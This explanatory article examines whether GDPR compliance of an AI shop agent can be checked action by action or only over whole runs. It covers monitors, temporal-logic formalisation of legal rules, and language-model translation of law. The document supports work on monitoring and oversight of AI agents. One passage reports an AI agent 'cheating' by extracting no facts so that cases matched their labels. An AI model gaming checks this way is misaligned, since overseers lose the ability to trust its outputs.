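# Can legal compliance be checked action by action, or only over whole trajectories?

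## What a compliance monitor sees and what the law asks of it

Compliance monitoring means checking what a system does against the rules that bind it, either while the system runs or afterwards from its records. When a program does the checking, computer scientists call it runtime verification. The program reads a record of the system's behaviour and reports whether that behaviour complies with a given rule. The rule can come from an engineer's specification or from a statute. With statutes, it is difficult to say whether the checker can judge each action as it happens or must wait and judge a whole sequence of actions together. This matters because a checker that has to wait can often only report an unlawful act, not stop it.

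Whether compliance can be checked action by action or only over whole trajectories depends on the legal obligation. The European Union's law on personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), is a useful test case because a few of its articles contain bans, preconditions, limits on amount and duties to act.

### A shop agent and its policy

An online shop might use an AI agent, meaning a language model that can call software tools, to handle its customer service. The agent can look up orders, place new ones, issue refunds, and send service notices and marketing email. In *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026) test their compliance monitor, C-Trace, on an agent like this, and the shop's policy here follows theirs. The policy declares three purposes, ties each tool to one of them, and lists the data each purpose needs.

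| Tool | Purpose | Data the purpose needs |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a customer | Support | Email address, order number |
| Issue a refund | Support | Email address, order number |
| Notify a customer | Support | Email address, order number |
| Place an order | Sales | Email address, order number |
| Send marketing email | Marketing | Email address |

Marketing also needs the customer's consent. For support, the shop relies instead on its legitimate interest in helping its customers, which is a separate ground under the GDPR.

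Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a pair of shoes, and the agent calls the lookup tool with the customer's email address, order number, date of birth and government ID number. That call is unlawful under the policy because support doesn't need the date of birth or the ID number. A checker can determine this from the call and the policy alone.

Suppose instead that the lookup and the refund go through properly, and the customer then types that they agreed to marketing yesterday and would like to be signed up. They never did agree. The agent sends a marketing email. Nothing in that call looks wrong: it carries only an email address, for a purpose the policy declares. It is unlawful because the customer never opted in, and the same call, character for character, would have been fine after an opt-in. (C-Trace records consent only when it comes through the shop's own mechanism, such as an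 opt-in form. A claim in the chat is just text.)

The case is harder if the agent, while looking for the shoes, opens all the customer's other orders, forty of them over six years. Each lookup carries an email address and an order number, as the policy allows. Together, the lookups give the agent a purchase history it doesn't need to refund one pair of shoes. Kahani and colleagues' rule on excess data compares each call separately with the list, so it would pass all forty. The data is excessive only in total, and it isn't obvious at which lookup it became so.

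### Events, traces and verdicts

An *event* is one recorded action or occurrence, with its time and details. C-Trace uses six types of event: a user's message, the agent's reply, a tool call, the tool's result, a grant of consent, and an erasure. The monitor labels each event with the kinds of data it carries and the purposes it serves. A *trace* is the ordered record of events in one run. Papers on AI agents often call it a trajectory.

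A *monitor* is a program that reads a trace and reports a verdict on whether the trace follows a rule. It can work online, on a run in progress, or offline, on a stored record. In the strict sense used in *Monitoring Data Minimisation* (Pinisetty, Antignac and colleagues, 2018), a monitor does not interfere with the system it watches. C-Trace goes further by sitting between the agent and its tools, and can allow a call, remove data from it or block it.

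The verdict is satisfied, violated or undecided, and the definitions are stricter than the everyday words suggest. Write σ for the trace so far, σ′ for a possible continuation (which may be empty), and φ for the set of traces that keep the rule. Pinisetty and colleagues then define the verdicts as follows:

- satisfied, if σ followed by σ′ is in φ for every σ′;
- violated, if σ followed by σ′ is outside φ for every σ′;
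- undecided, in all other cases.

So a monitor reports "satisfied" only when nothing that happens later could break the rule, and "violated" only when nothing later could repair it.

Under the rule "no marketing email before the customer's first consent", the verdict is undecided while the agent handles the refund, since the agent might still send an email too early. If it does, the verdict becomes violated, and an opt-in five minutes later does not change that. If the customer opts in first, the verdict becomes permanently satisfied, because any later email comes after the first consent.

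But customers can withdraw consent. A rule closer to the law would be "no marketing email unless the customer has consented and has not since withdrawn". Under that rule, the verdict stays undecided even after the customer opts in, because the customer might later withdraw and the agent might then send an email. The monitor can detect a violation as soon as it occurs, but as long as the run may continue, it can never report that the shop has satisfied the rule. A shop that waited for that report before acting would therefore never act. For a great many legal prohibitions, "undecided" is the normal verdict for a system that complies.

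### Four kinds of check

Monitors differ in how much of the record they need and in when they can give a verdict.

| Kind of check | What it reads | When it decides | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless check | The current event and a fixed policy | At each event | A government ID number in a refund lookup |
| Check with memory | The current event and what the monitor has stored about earlier ones | At each event | A marketing email with no earlier consent |
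| Whole-run check | The trace up to some later event, a deadline or the end of the run | Only when that point arrives | Whether the shop erased a customer's data after a request |
| Multi-run check | Several runs, or a real run beside runs that could have happened | After comparing them | Whether the shop could have decided the refund with less data |

The check with memory is the one people most often misclassify. Like a memoryless check, it decides at every step and can block the marketing email before it leaves the shop, but it also needs a stored record of whether the customer has opted in. "Per step" can therefore describe either a check that reads only the current action or one that gives a verdict at each action while also remembering the past. Someone who says consent cannot be checked step by step usually means without memory, while someone who says it can be checked that way usually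 means with memory, so the two do not disagree.

Kahani and colleagues confuse these meanings when they write that all four GDPR principles in C-Trace constrain an event by what happened earlier in the dialogue. Only their formulas for consent and erasure depend on earlier events. Their formulas for purpose and excess data compare each labelled event with the policy and ignore the rest of the trace. By the definitions above, C-Trace runs two checks with memory and two memoryless ones, and it decides all four at every step.

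The erasure example in the table needs a whole-run check because it concerns a duty to do something. Computer scientists call a duty to act eventually a liveness property. They call a rule a safety property if every violation can be detected at a definite point in the run. The refund example takes several runs to check. If the shop refunds any order less than thirty days old, the agent needs to know only whether the purchase was made within the last thirty days, not the exact date. You can't tell this from a trace of one refund, which contains one date and one decision. You have to compare refunds with different dates and the same result.

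The forty lookups fit more than one row, depending on the shop's policy. If the policy allows "at most three orders per refund request", a monitor with a counter can stop the fourth lookup. If the policy only bars the agent from gathering more than it needs, somebody has to look at the whole run and decide what the request required.

### What the GDPR requires

In the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), the *data subject* is the person the data are about, and the *controller* is whoever determines why and how to process the data. Here the shop is the controller. *Processing* covers almost anything done with data, including retrieving and consulting them, so every lookup counts as processing. The wording that follows is from the 2016 text, which was still in force in December 2026.

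Article 5(1)(b), on purpose limitation, requires controllers to collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not process them further in ways incompatible with those purposes. A new purpose may well be compatible with the original one. If the new use is based on neither consent nor a suitable law, Article 6(4) requires the controller to consider, among other things, the link between the old and new purposes, the context of collection, the nature of the data, the consequences for the person, and the safeguards. The shop's policy is cruder because it rules out every undeclared purpose, including some that a court might find compatible. It also does not take into account the purpose for which the shop originally collected an email address.

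Article 5(1)(c), on data minimisation, requires data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary in relation to the purposes". It doesn't list fields or give a number. The list in the shop's policy is the shop's own interpretation of "necessary", and a regulator could interpret the word differently. The article also refers to the data itself and doesn't mention single operations, so forty permitted lookups can still be a problem when taken together.

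Under Article 5(1)(e), on storage limitation, the controller may keep data in a form that identifies people "for no longer than is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. Longer storage is allowed, with safeguards, for archiving in the public interest, research and statistics. The article sets no period, so a monitor has no time limit to check against until the shop chooses one.

Article 6(1) makes processing lawful only if at least one of six grounds applies. One is the data subject's consent for one or more specific purposes. Four others cover processing necessary for a contract with the person, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's vital interests, or a public task. The last is the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party, unless the person's own interests or rights override them. Since any one ground is enough, Article 6(1) does not by itself prohibit marketing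 without consent. The shop's agent needs consent because the shop chose it as its ground for marketing, and a monitor needs a written record of that choice.

Under the definition in Article 4(11), consent must also be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. An opt-in event in a trace shows that someone ticked a box at 10:14, but not whether they understood what they were agreeing to.

Under Article 7(3) the data subject may withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. Withdrawal does not affect the lawfulness of earlier processing based on consent. If the shop sends an email at ten, the customer withdraws at eleven and the shop sends another at noon, only the noon email lacks a basis in consent. A monitor that kept only a list of everyone who had ever opted in would wrongly pass the noon email, because it would have no record of the order of events.

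Article 17, headed *Right to erasure ('right to be forgotten')*, gives people the right to have the controller erase their data "without undue delay" where one of several grounds applies. Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains these grounds in *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*. They include cases where the controller no longer needs the data for the purpose of the processing, the person has withdrawn consent and no other lawful basis remains, the person objects to direct marketing, or the processing was unlawful. Article 17(3) makes exceptions, such as when another law obliges the controller to keep the data. C-Trace covers a related rule, that no event after an erasure event may disclose that person's data. A shop could follow that rule and still keep the data in its database.

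Article 5(2) makes the controller responsible for complying with all the other Article 5 duties and requires it to be able to demonstrate that it does. A shop whose agent behaved impeccably but left no usable record therefore still has a compliance problem.

### The Digital Omnibus has not changed these articles

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, including the GDPR. One amendment would change Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR, which currently says that further processing for archiving in the public interest, research or statistics shall "not be considered to be incompatible" with the original purpose. The new text would treat such processing as compatible "independent of the conditions of Article 6(4)", according to a side-by-side comparison by Compliance & Risks, a compliance-software vendor.

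The digital-rights group EDRi objects in *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that this weakens purpose limitation, especially because the proposal also widens the definition of scientific research. EDRi expects large commercial projects, including AI development, to claim the exemption. The amendment would make no difference to the shop's three declared purposes, but it could matter a good deal if the shop trained a new model on its customers' chats and called that research.

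None of this was law in early December 2026. The Council of the EU announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations can start only when the European Parliament has also agreed a position, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026). On 7 December the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* (2026) that work in the Parliament had paused because of a split inside its largest group, the centre-right EPP. The AI part of the Omnibus moved faster. *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a Council paper, scheduled that part for the Council's approval on 29 June.

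### Why agents make the question pressing

In conventional shop software, a programmer fixes the order of operations. An `if` statement checks the customer's consent before the code sends marketing email, and an auditor who reads that code once learns something about every future run. The trace still matters, but much of the compliance work is done before the program starts.

An agent has no such fixed path. During the conversation, the model picks the tools, fills in their arguments and decides what to tell the customer. With five tools, a run of ten calls can follow 5¹⁰ different sequences, nearly ten million, even ignoring differences in the arguments. Kahani and colleagues point out that the same agent can comply in one dialogue and break the law in the next with no change to its code, prompt or model weights.

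That weakens two common safeguards. Red-teaming, in which testers attack an agent with hostile prompts before release, scores the conversations they tried but doesn't block anything in later ones. Guardrail filters run live, but they typically screen one message or tool call at a time. These memoryless checks can catch the government ID number, but they can't tell whether the recipient of a marketing email had opted in before it was sent.

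## Turning legal text into rules a machine can check

Before a monitor can check the shop's agent against the GDPR, somebody has to rewrite the regulation as rules about events. In *Monitoring the GDPR*, Arfelt, Basin and Debois (2019) look in each clause for an action that triggers a duty and an action that the duty requires or forbids. They name both actions, list the details a log must hold about each, and write a formula that connects them. They write no formula for a clause without observable actions.

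Arfelt and colleagues split Article 17, on erasure, into three rules: the controller must delete the data within 30 days of a request, must not use the data after deleting them, and must tell any processor (a company that handles data on the controller's behalf) it shared them with. They write no formula for the exceptions in Article 17(3). The rules also depend on who splits the article. Arfelt and colleagues label the rule about telling processors 17(2), but that paragraph concerns data the controller has made public, and the duty to tell recipients about an erasure is in Article 19.

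### Building one rule: access within 30 days

Arfelt and colleagues write their rules in metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL). "First-order" means that the rules can have variables for people and data, "temporal" means that they can refer to the order of events, and "metric" means that they can specify how much time passes between events.

Article 15 gives people a right of access to the data a controller holds about them. Two events are enough for a simple version of the rule: `access_request(d)`, in which person d asks for access, and `grant_access(d)`, in which the controller gives it. A first attempt might be:

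```
access_request(d) IMPLIES grant_access(d)
```

This is far too strict. A formula with no temporal operator concerns a single moment, so the shop would have to grant access at the instant the customer asks. The operator EVENTUALLY allows the answer to come later:

```
access_request(d) IMPLIES EVENTUALLY grant_access(d)
```

Now the rule is too lenient, because a shop that has ignored a request for ten years might still answer tomorrow. A time interval fixes that:

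```
access_request(d) IMPLIES EVENTUALLY[0,30d] grant_access(d)
```

This still covers only one person at one moment. The full rule has to hold for everyone, throughout the trace:

```
ALWAYS FORALL d. (access_request(d) IMPLIES EVENTUALLY[0,30d] grant_access(d))
```

MonPoly, the monitoring program that Arfelt and colleagues use, adds the opening ALWAYS and FORALL by itself, so people usually write the shorter version.

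Two more operators look backwards. With ONCE, the shop can require that its agent never sends out a customer's file unasked: `grant_access(d) IMPLIES ONCE access_request(d)`. SINCE combines a past event with what has or hasn't happened after it. If the log counts time in whole days, this formula is true when a request is overdue:

```
(NOT grant_access(d)) SINCE[31d,∞) access_request(d)
```

It means d asked at least 31 days ago and has had no access since. A monitor could use it to catch late answers without looking ahead, as long as something enters the log between the deadline and the late answer.

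In the exact definitions, the trace has points 0, 1, 2 and so on, and τᵢ is the time at point i. Several events can share a point.

| Formula | True at point i if |
|---|---|
| EVENTUALLY[a,b] φ | φ is true at some point j ≥ i, with τⱼ − τᵢ between a and b |
| ONCE[a,b] φ | φ is true at some point j ≤ i, with τᵢ − τⱼ between a and b |
| φ SINCE[a,b] ψ | ψ is true at some point j ≤ i, with τᵢ − τⱼ between a and b, and φ is true at every point after j up to and including i |
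| ALWAYS φ | φ is true at every point j ≥ i |

Without an interval, any distance in time will do.

Even the 30-day limit is an interpretation. Article 12(3) of the GDPR gives the controller one month, which it can extend by two more for complex or numerous requests if it tells the person in time. So the formula is one day too strict for a request made in mid-July and two days too lenient for one made in mid-February in a non-leap year. It also reports a violation whenever the shop lawfully takes an extension.

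### Which articles can become rules

The GDPR has 99 articles, and Arfelt and colleagues sort nearly all of them into four groups.

| Group | Articles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No bearing on whether one organisation complies | 1–4, 6(2)–(4), 23, 51–84, 92–99 | Set-up of the supervisory authorities |
| About the organisation, not its systems' behaviour | 24–29, 31–50, 85–91 | Appointing a data protection officer |
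| Needing interpretation | 5(1)(a), (b), (d) and (f), 5(2), 7(1), (2) and (4), 8, 10–12, 13(3)–(4), 14, 16, 19, 20, 22, 30 | Keeping data accurate |
| Formalised | 5(1)(c) and (e), 6(1), 7(3), 13(1), 15(1), 17(1)–(2), 18(1)–(2), 21(1) | Access within 30 days |

Eighty whole articles fall into the top two groups. The formalised rules come from parts of eight articles, and they include two that no monitor can check as written, one on data minimisation and one on storage limitation. Article 9, which restricts the use of health data and other sensitive categories, appears in none of the lists.

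Some of the placements are debatable. Article 6(4) is grouped with the provisions for member states, yet it sets out what controllers must consider before they reuse data for a new purpose. Article 33 requires a controller to report most data breaches to the authority within 72 hours, which has the same form as the access rule. Arfelt and colleagues leave it out because such actions "do not happen at scale", so their sorting partly reflects what is worth automating. Their sorting also suits the systems of 2019. They put data transfers to other countries under organisational matters, but an agent that can pick its own tools might make such a transfer in a single call.

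Purpose limitation, Article 5(1)(b), is one of the provisions that need interpretation. Kahani and colleagues' C-Trace can still check purposes automatically because the shop has already interpreted the provision in its policy.

### What the rules leave to people

Article 6(1) requires a lawful ground for all processing. With the event names shortened, Arfelt and colleagues write it like this:

```
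use(data, item, d) IMPLIES ONCE (consent(d, data) OR legal_grounds(d, data))
```

The event `legal_grounds` records that the organisation claims a ground other than consent. The monitor can check that the claim exists, but not whether a court would accept it. If the shop's software logged such a claim for every customer who opened an account, the monitor would pass every later use of the data covered by the claim.

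The `consent` event records the person and the class of data but not the purpose, although Article 6(1)(a) requires consent to specific purposes. Under this formula, a customer who agreed to delivery notices by email would also count as having agreed to marketing.

People also have to check the content of messages. Under Article 13 the controller must inform people when it collects their data, and a log can show that it sent a message, but not whether the message contained what the article requires. For erasure, a single deletion-request event stands for all the grounds in Article 17(1), and the exceptions are missing. Suppose a customer asks the shop to erase an invoice that tax law requires it to keep. If the shop logs this as a deletion request and rightly refuses, the monitor will report a violation after 30 days. Somebody therefore has to decide whether the request is valid before it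 enters the log.

Arfelt and colleagues propose that human auditors read samples of messages and judge whether the company's way of responding is lawful, and that the monitor then check that the company responded every time. They tested the monitor on a foundation's log of grant applications and found real violations.

### DAPRECO and the four requirements

DAPRECO, a knowledge base by Robaldo, Bartolini and colleagues, is a much larger attempt to put the GDPR into logic. It contains over 900 formulae, and its makers say it covers most of the regulation except Articles 51 to 76, which deal with supervisory authorities and the European Data Protection Board. Legal experts helped validate a small part of the knowledge base.

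Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić (2024), in *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification*, converted 966 DAPRECO formulae to MFOTL and began to revise them. They wanted rules for an enforcer, a program that can block some of a system's actions and trigger others. They set four requirements for such rules:

- *Enforceable*: an enforcer can keep the system compliant at all times, ideally stepping in only when the system would otherwise break the rule.
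- *Instrumentable*: the real system can report every event in the rule, and can let the enforcer block or trigger the actions that the rule assumes it controls.
- *Faithful*: the rule captures an acceptable reading of the law, and each event has a documented meaning precise enough for programmers to log the right thing.
- *Understandable*: legal and technical experts can both read the rule after moderate training.

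A tool can check only whether a rule is enforceable. Technical experts judge whether the system fits the rule, and legal experts judge whether the rule fits the law.

One error they found concerns Article 7(1). Under that article, a controller that relies on consent must be able to prove that the person consented. The DAPRECO formula has many variables, but its timing, after conversion, comes down to this:

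```
(processing AND consent_given) IMPLIES can_demonstrate
```

This formula has the same flaw as the first attempt at the access rule. Without a temporal operator, it requires proof only if the customer consents at the moment the shop processes the data. If the customer opts in on Monday and the shop sends an email on Thursday, the formula requires no proof. Hublet and colleagues corrected this by writing `ONCE consent_given`. They also changed the vocabulary, because the formula based processing on a purpose, while the article bases it on consent.

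Article 7(1) was the example DAPRECO's developers had used to demonstrate their validation by legal experts. Hublet and colleagues suggest that the experts missed the problem because nobody had documented what the events meant, and because DAPRECO's original logic represents time in a very complicated way. Parts of that logic had no formal semantics, so they had to reconstruct the meaning from textual descriptions, and their study involved no lawyers. The mistake is clear in the converted formula, but these limitations make it a little less certain in the original.

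The corrected rule is enforceable because the enforcer can block any processing for which the system can't prove earlier consent. But the system itself has to report whether it can prove consent, so the difficult legal question has to be answered during logging.

It is easy to get the timing of a rule wrong. Arfelt and colleagues give two versions of their rule against using erased data. The version in their explanation forbids any use after the request for deletion, while the one in their list of formulas forbids any use after the deletion itself. Under the first, stricter version, the shop could not even consult the customer's record to work out what to delete.

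### Governatori's objection

Errors like these can be corrected, but *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (Governatori, 2014) questions whether temporal logic is suitable for legal norms at all. The paper criticizes linear temporal logic (LTL), a simpler relative of MFOTL without variables or time intervals. In LTL, G means "always" and F means "eventually".

Governatori doubts that formulas about what always or eventually happens can capture how legal rules handle breaches and exceptions. An engineer's specification describes what a system will do, so a system that does something else contradicts it. A legal duty, however, still applies after it is breached, and the breach may create a further duty to compensate for it. Legal rules also have exceptions, so a prohibition and a permission can cover the same act, and one must override the other.

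The test case is a fictional Privacy Act, modelled on Australian law, with three sections:

1. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it excuses the collection.
3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they have permission to collect personal information.

Suppose a firm with no court order collects both personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. Section 2 excuses the collection of personal information but doesn't make it permitted, so the firm never met the condition in section 3 and its collection of medical information was illegal. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges, and all of them agreed.

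A stands for collecting personal information, B for destroying it, C for having a court order and D for collecting medical information. The symbol ¬ means "not" and → means "implies". The firm's conduct satisfies all four formulas in Governatori's formalisation.

| Formula | Intended meaning | Why it is true here |
|---|---|---|
| ¬C → (¬A ⊗ B) | Without an order, do not collect; if you do, destroying the data makes up for it | The firm destroyed the data |
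| C → FA | With an order, you may collect personal information | There was no order |
| G¬A → G¬D | If you may not collect personal information, you may not collect medical information | The firm did collect personal information, so the condition fails |
| FA → FD | If you may collect personal information, you may collect medical information | The firm collected both |

Governatori defines the operator ⊗ for duties that compensate for a breach. The firm is compliant under the formulas, but the lawyers say it broke the law.

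Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the fault lies in the formulas and not in LTL. The formulas treat "permitted" as "will eventually happen", but a firm with a court order may never collect anything. The third formula has a similar defect, since it turns a rule about what firms *may* do into one about what they *actually* do. Alechina and colleagues instead describe the violating runs directly:

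```
F(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬F B)))
```

The formula matches any run in which, at some point, there is no court order and the firm either collects medical information or collects personal information that it never later destroys. The firm's run matches because it collected medical information. Two similar formulas match the fully compliant runs and the "weakly compliant" ones, in which the firm makes up for every breach. Every possible run matches exactly one of the three formulas.

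This answers the paradox, and Governatori had already conceded that the example shows only that one formalisation fails. The remaining complaint is that people still have to do the legal reasoning. To write their formulas, Alechina and colleagues first had to work out that only a court order permits either kind of collection. The logic did not derive that from the three sections. If the legislature added a second exception to section 1, say for people who agree to the collection, somebody would have to work out its effect on section 3 and rewrite all three formulas.

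Governatori prefers defeasible deontic logic, in which each legal rule stays separate and a ranking determines which rule applies when two conflict. For the shop, one rule would forbid marketing email, another would permit it to customers who have opted in, and the permission would rank higher. A new exception can then be added as another rule. Other logics combine duties with time. *Governing Governance* (2017) describes one that can express a duty to act before a deadline if some condition holds, and in which duties carry over from one moment to the next until somebody discharges them.

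Despite this objection, temporal logic can still be used for monitoring if the law is translated carefully. A monitor has to identify the runs that break the law, and temporal logic can describe those runs once a person has settled the exceptions. Duties that arise from a breach need some care. Article 17 obliges a controller to erase data that it processed unlawfully, but erasing the data doesn't excuse the unlawful processing. If the shop's agent retrieves a government ID number it had no reason to see, and the shop then deletes its copy, the shop has met its duty to erase but has still broken the rule on excess data. Two formulas with separate verdicts represent this correctly, whereas a single formula with Governatori's ⊗ would let the deletion cancel the breach.

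### Translation by language models

Experienced coders can encode only four or five pages of law a day, according to Horner, Mateis, Governatori et al. (2025) in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*. The researchers had language models translate part of an Australian telecommunications code into defeasible deontic logic and compared the output with 52 rules written by experts. The best overall result came from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with extra training on the task. Of its 45 rules, 36 (80%) matched an expert's rule in both conditions and conclusion, which covered 69% of the experts' rules.

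Cross-references between clauses caused errors. One clause allows a supplier to close a complaint if it has complied with certain other clauses. The models introduced a term for "complied with clause (c)" but never used it when they translated clause (c), so that part of the rule could never apply.

Those models are now old, and newer ones do far better on at least one kind of legal text. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had models turn US tax forms and their instructions into programs, then ran the programs on tax returns that accountants had prepared separately. After a single pass, the program by OpenAI's GPT-6 got 95% of the returns entirely right, compared with 55% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 52.5% for Claude Opus 5.5. After the models repaired their programs against a different set of worked returns, GPT-6 reached 100%, and Opus 5.5 reached 95% with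 the better of two repair methods.

The repair step depends on worked examples with known answers. Tax forms have these for every box, and the forms are also more concrete than the statutes behind them. Nobody has known answers for GDPR terms like "necessary" or "without undue delay". Horner and colleagues point out that only a court can give an authoritative interpretation, and only for provisions that come before it. Human coders are a poor substitute because they often disagree. In an earlier experiment they cite, three experienced coders independently translated the same parts of the Australian Copyright Act into rules, and only about 3% of their rules agreed in meaning. After the coders settled on common terms, agreement rose to between 26% and 53%.

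Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine models each turn ten EU provisions, including Articles 6, 9, 17 and 22 of the GDPR, into a tree of yes-or-no conditions. A solver then searched for combinations of facts on which two trees gave opposite answers. Even trees with very similar structures disagreed on many cases. Some of the disagreements reflected real legal controversies. For example, the models' trees were evenly split on whether the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use biometric data to sort people by race for law enforcement. This method can't show which model is right, but it gives a lawyer a list of concrete cases to decide.

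In *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) had one AI agent draft scenarios and GDPR rules while four others checked them. Of the drafts, 400 passed the automated checks, and human reviewers selected 120 of the clearest for closer study. The paper gives no overall accuracy rate. The agents did well where a right depends on a short list of conditions, as with the right to take one's data to another company, but badly with absolute rights, narrow exceptions and breaches that consist of failing to act.

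In one scenario, an employer hires an outside provider to run health checks on its machine operators. Article 9 allows health professionals to process medical data for this purpose. The agents' rule treated the whole programme as one unit, so it also let the employer's personnel department use workers' anxiety scores and medication records. The rule was logically consistent and passed the automated checks, but it allowed unlawful data use. The agent that extracted facts also sometimes cheated by extracting none, so that a case labelled "false" would come out false.

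Human review can miss errors too. In a small trial in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a model translated four main statements into code. Reviewers accepted three incorrect translations and discovered the errors only while preparing the paper. One translation measured the distance to a satellite along the ground, ignoring its altitude.

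These results are weak evidence of how well a model would write rules in MFOTL. Vernie and Grabmair's trees have no operators for time, and neither do Nguyen and colleagues' rules, which consist of conditions and exceptions. The DAPRECO formula for Article 7(1) failed because it was missing one ONCE operator, and a test that leaves out the order of events can't detect that kind of mistake.

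## Testing whether a rule can be checked one action at a time

A formalised rule divides all possible traces into lawful and unlawful ones. That division determines what kind of check the rule needs, so rules from quite different areas of law can go through the same four questions:

1. Can two traces contain the same events, one trace lawful and the other not? If so, a memoryless check is not enough.
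2. Does every violation show in some finite beginning of the trace? If not, some violations never become visible.
3. Whatever has happened so far, can a monitor still reach a final verdict? If not, it may run forever without reporting anything.
4. Does the rule compare runs? If so, one trace is not enough, however long it is.

Whether a program can also prevent violations depends on which actions it controls. All the answers apply to the formula, not to the legal article it formalizes. For example, a formula that gives Article 17 a 30-day limit gets a different answer from one that sets no limit.

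### Same events, different verdicts

Suppose two runs contain the same two events, an opt-in and a marketing email, in opposite orders. Only the run where the opt-in comes first is lawful. A memoryless check judges each event alone, so it gives each event the same result in both runs. It therefore has to pass both runs or fail both, and is wrong about one of them.

Compliance can depend on how many times an action occurs, as well as on the order of actions. If the policy allows three order lookups per refund, a fourth is unlawful even if it is identical to the first three. So "the same events" here means the same kinds of event, regardless of their order, number or clock times.

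A short proof shows exactly which rules a memoryless check can test. Let A be a set of permitted events, and let A* be the set of finite traces of events in A, including the empty trace. A check is exact if it passes every lawful trace and fails every unlawful one. As before, φ is the set of traces that comply with the rule.

**Claim.** Some memoryless check is exact for φ if and only if φ = A* for some set A.

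**Proof.** A memoryless check passes a trace when it passes every event in it. Let A be the set of events it passes. The traces it passes are exactly those in A*. If the check is exact, these are the lawful traces, so φ = A*. Conversely, if φ = A*, the check that passes only the events in A is exact.

The shop's ban on undeclared purposes has this form, with A containing every event whose label fits the policy. The consent rule doesn't have this form, because "opt-in, then email" is lawful, so A would have to contain the email. But then A* would also contain the unlawful trace with the email alone.

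If two traces with the same events get different verdicts, the rule needs memory, but some rules that need memory never produce such a pair. Suppose the policy lets the shop use a customer's chat either to train staff or to research products, but not both. A trace with both uses is unlawful in either order, and a trace with only one is lawful, so traces with the same events always get the same verdict. The rule still needs memory, because whether one use is lawful depends on whether the other has already happened. A complete test, which follows from the proof, is whether any unlawful trace consists entirely of events that each occur in some lawful trace. The rule needs memory exactly when such a trace exists.

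Whether a rule can be checked one action at a time also depends on what each event records. If the shop's email tool adds a field to each call stating that the customer's consent is on file, a memoryless check can read that field. The shop still has to store past consent, but it now does so in its customer database, and the monitor relies on that database being correct.

### Violations that show at a definite point

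Alpern and Schneider (1985) gave the standard definitions of safety and liveness in *Defining Liveness*. They treat every execution as infinite, repeating the last state forever if the program stops. Here σ denotes an infinite trace and σᵢ denotes its first i entries.

- φ is a *safety property* if, for every σ outside φ, there is some i such that σᵢ followed by any continuation at all is outside φ.
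- φ is a *liveness property* if every finite trace has some continuation that puts the whole trace in φ.

A violation of a safety property happens at an identifiable point, such as when the shop sends an email without consent, and nothing afterwards can repair it. A liveness property can still be satisfied after any finite trace. If the rule requires only that the shop eventually erase data after a request, the shop can still comply after doing nothing for years.

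Many legal rules combine safety and liveness, such as "after an erasure request, the shop must erase the data, and until then must not use them for anything else". The ban on other uses is a safety property, and the duty to erase is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every rule φ about single traces is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Let S be the smallest safety property that contains φ, and let L contain every trace that is either in φ or outside S. The traces in both S and L are exactly those in φ. L is a liveness property because every finite trace has a continuation in L. If some finite trace had none, all its continuations would be in S but outside φ. Removing them from S would leave a smaller safety property that still contained φ, which contradicts the choice of S.

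This split is useful in practice because S is the part of the rule whose violations a monitor can detect. A monitor reports "violated" when the trace leaves S, because no continuation can then comply with the rule.

A deadline turns a duty to act into a safety property, since an access request still unanswered on day 31 has permanently broken the 30-day rule. In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) classify deadlines differently. They describe a rule that a program must release a resource within ten steps of acquiring it as a mixture of safety and liveness, because they count a program that stops after eight steps without releasing the resource as having broken the rule, even though it could still have complied within the next two. That convention doesn't suit the GDPR, where a request left unanswered for eight days is not yet a breach. What counts as a run also matters. If a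 customer asks for erasure and closes the chat, the shop's duty continues, so the trace to check is the shop's record rather than the chat transcript.

### When no verdict will ever come

A rule is *monitorable* if every finite trace has some finite continuation after which the verdict is "satisfied" or "violated". Pinisetty and colleagues give "every request is acknowledged" as an example of a rule that is not monitorable. If the system has acknowledged every request so far, a new one may arrive and go unanswered forever. If a request is still open, the system may still acknowledge it. The verdict is therefore "undecided" after every finite trace, and Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues (2025), in *Time for Timed Monitorability*, call monitoring such a rule futile.

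Every safety property is monitorable. At any point in a trace, either some continuation breaks the rule, and the violation shows at a finite point, or no continuation can break it, and the rule is already satisfied. Some liveness properties are monitorable too. For example, "The shop sends the customer a privacy notice at some point" can be judged satisfied as soon as the notice goes out. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, call it misleading to think that only safety properties can be monitored. They show that the monitorable rules include all safety properties, all rules for which every lawful trace has a finite beginning that guarantees satisfaction, and some rules that belong to neither group.

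A rule can be monitorable even though a monitor will miss many violations of it. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) discusses the rule "failure never occurs and success is eventually reached". This rule is monitorable under a widely used definition by Pnueli and Zaks, because a failure could always still occur and prove a violation. But a system that never fails and never succeeds breaks the rule without the monitor ever reaching a verdict. At least one stricter definition admits only safety properties, and would exclude this rule. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, arrange several of the competing definitions in a hierarchy, with computer-checked proofs.

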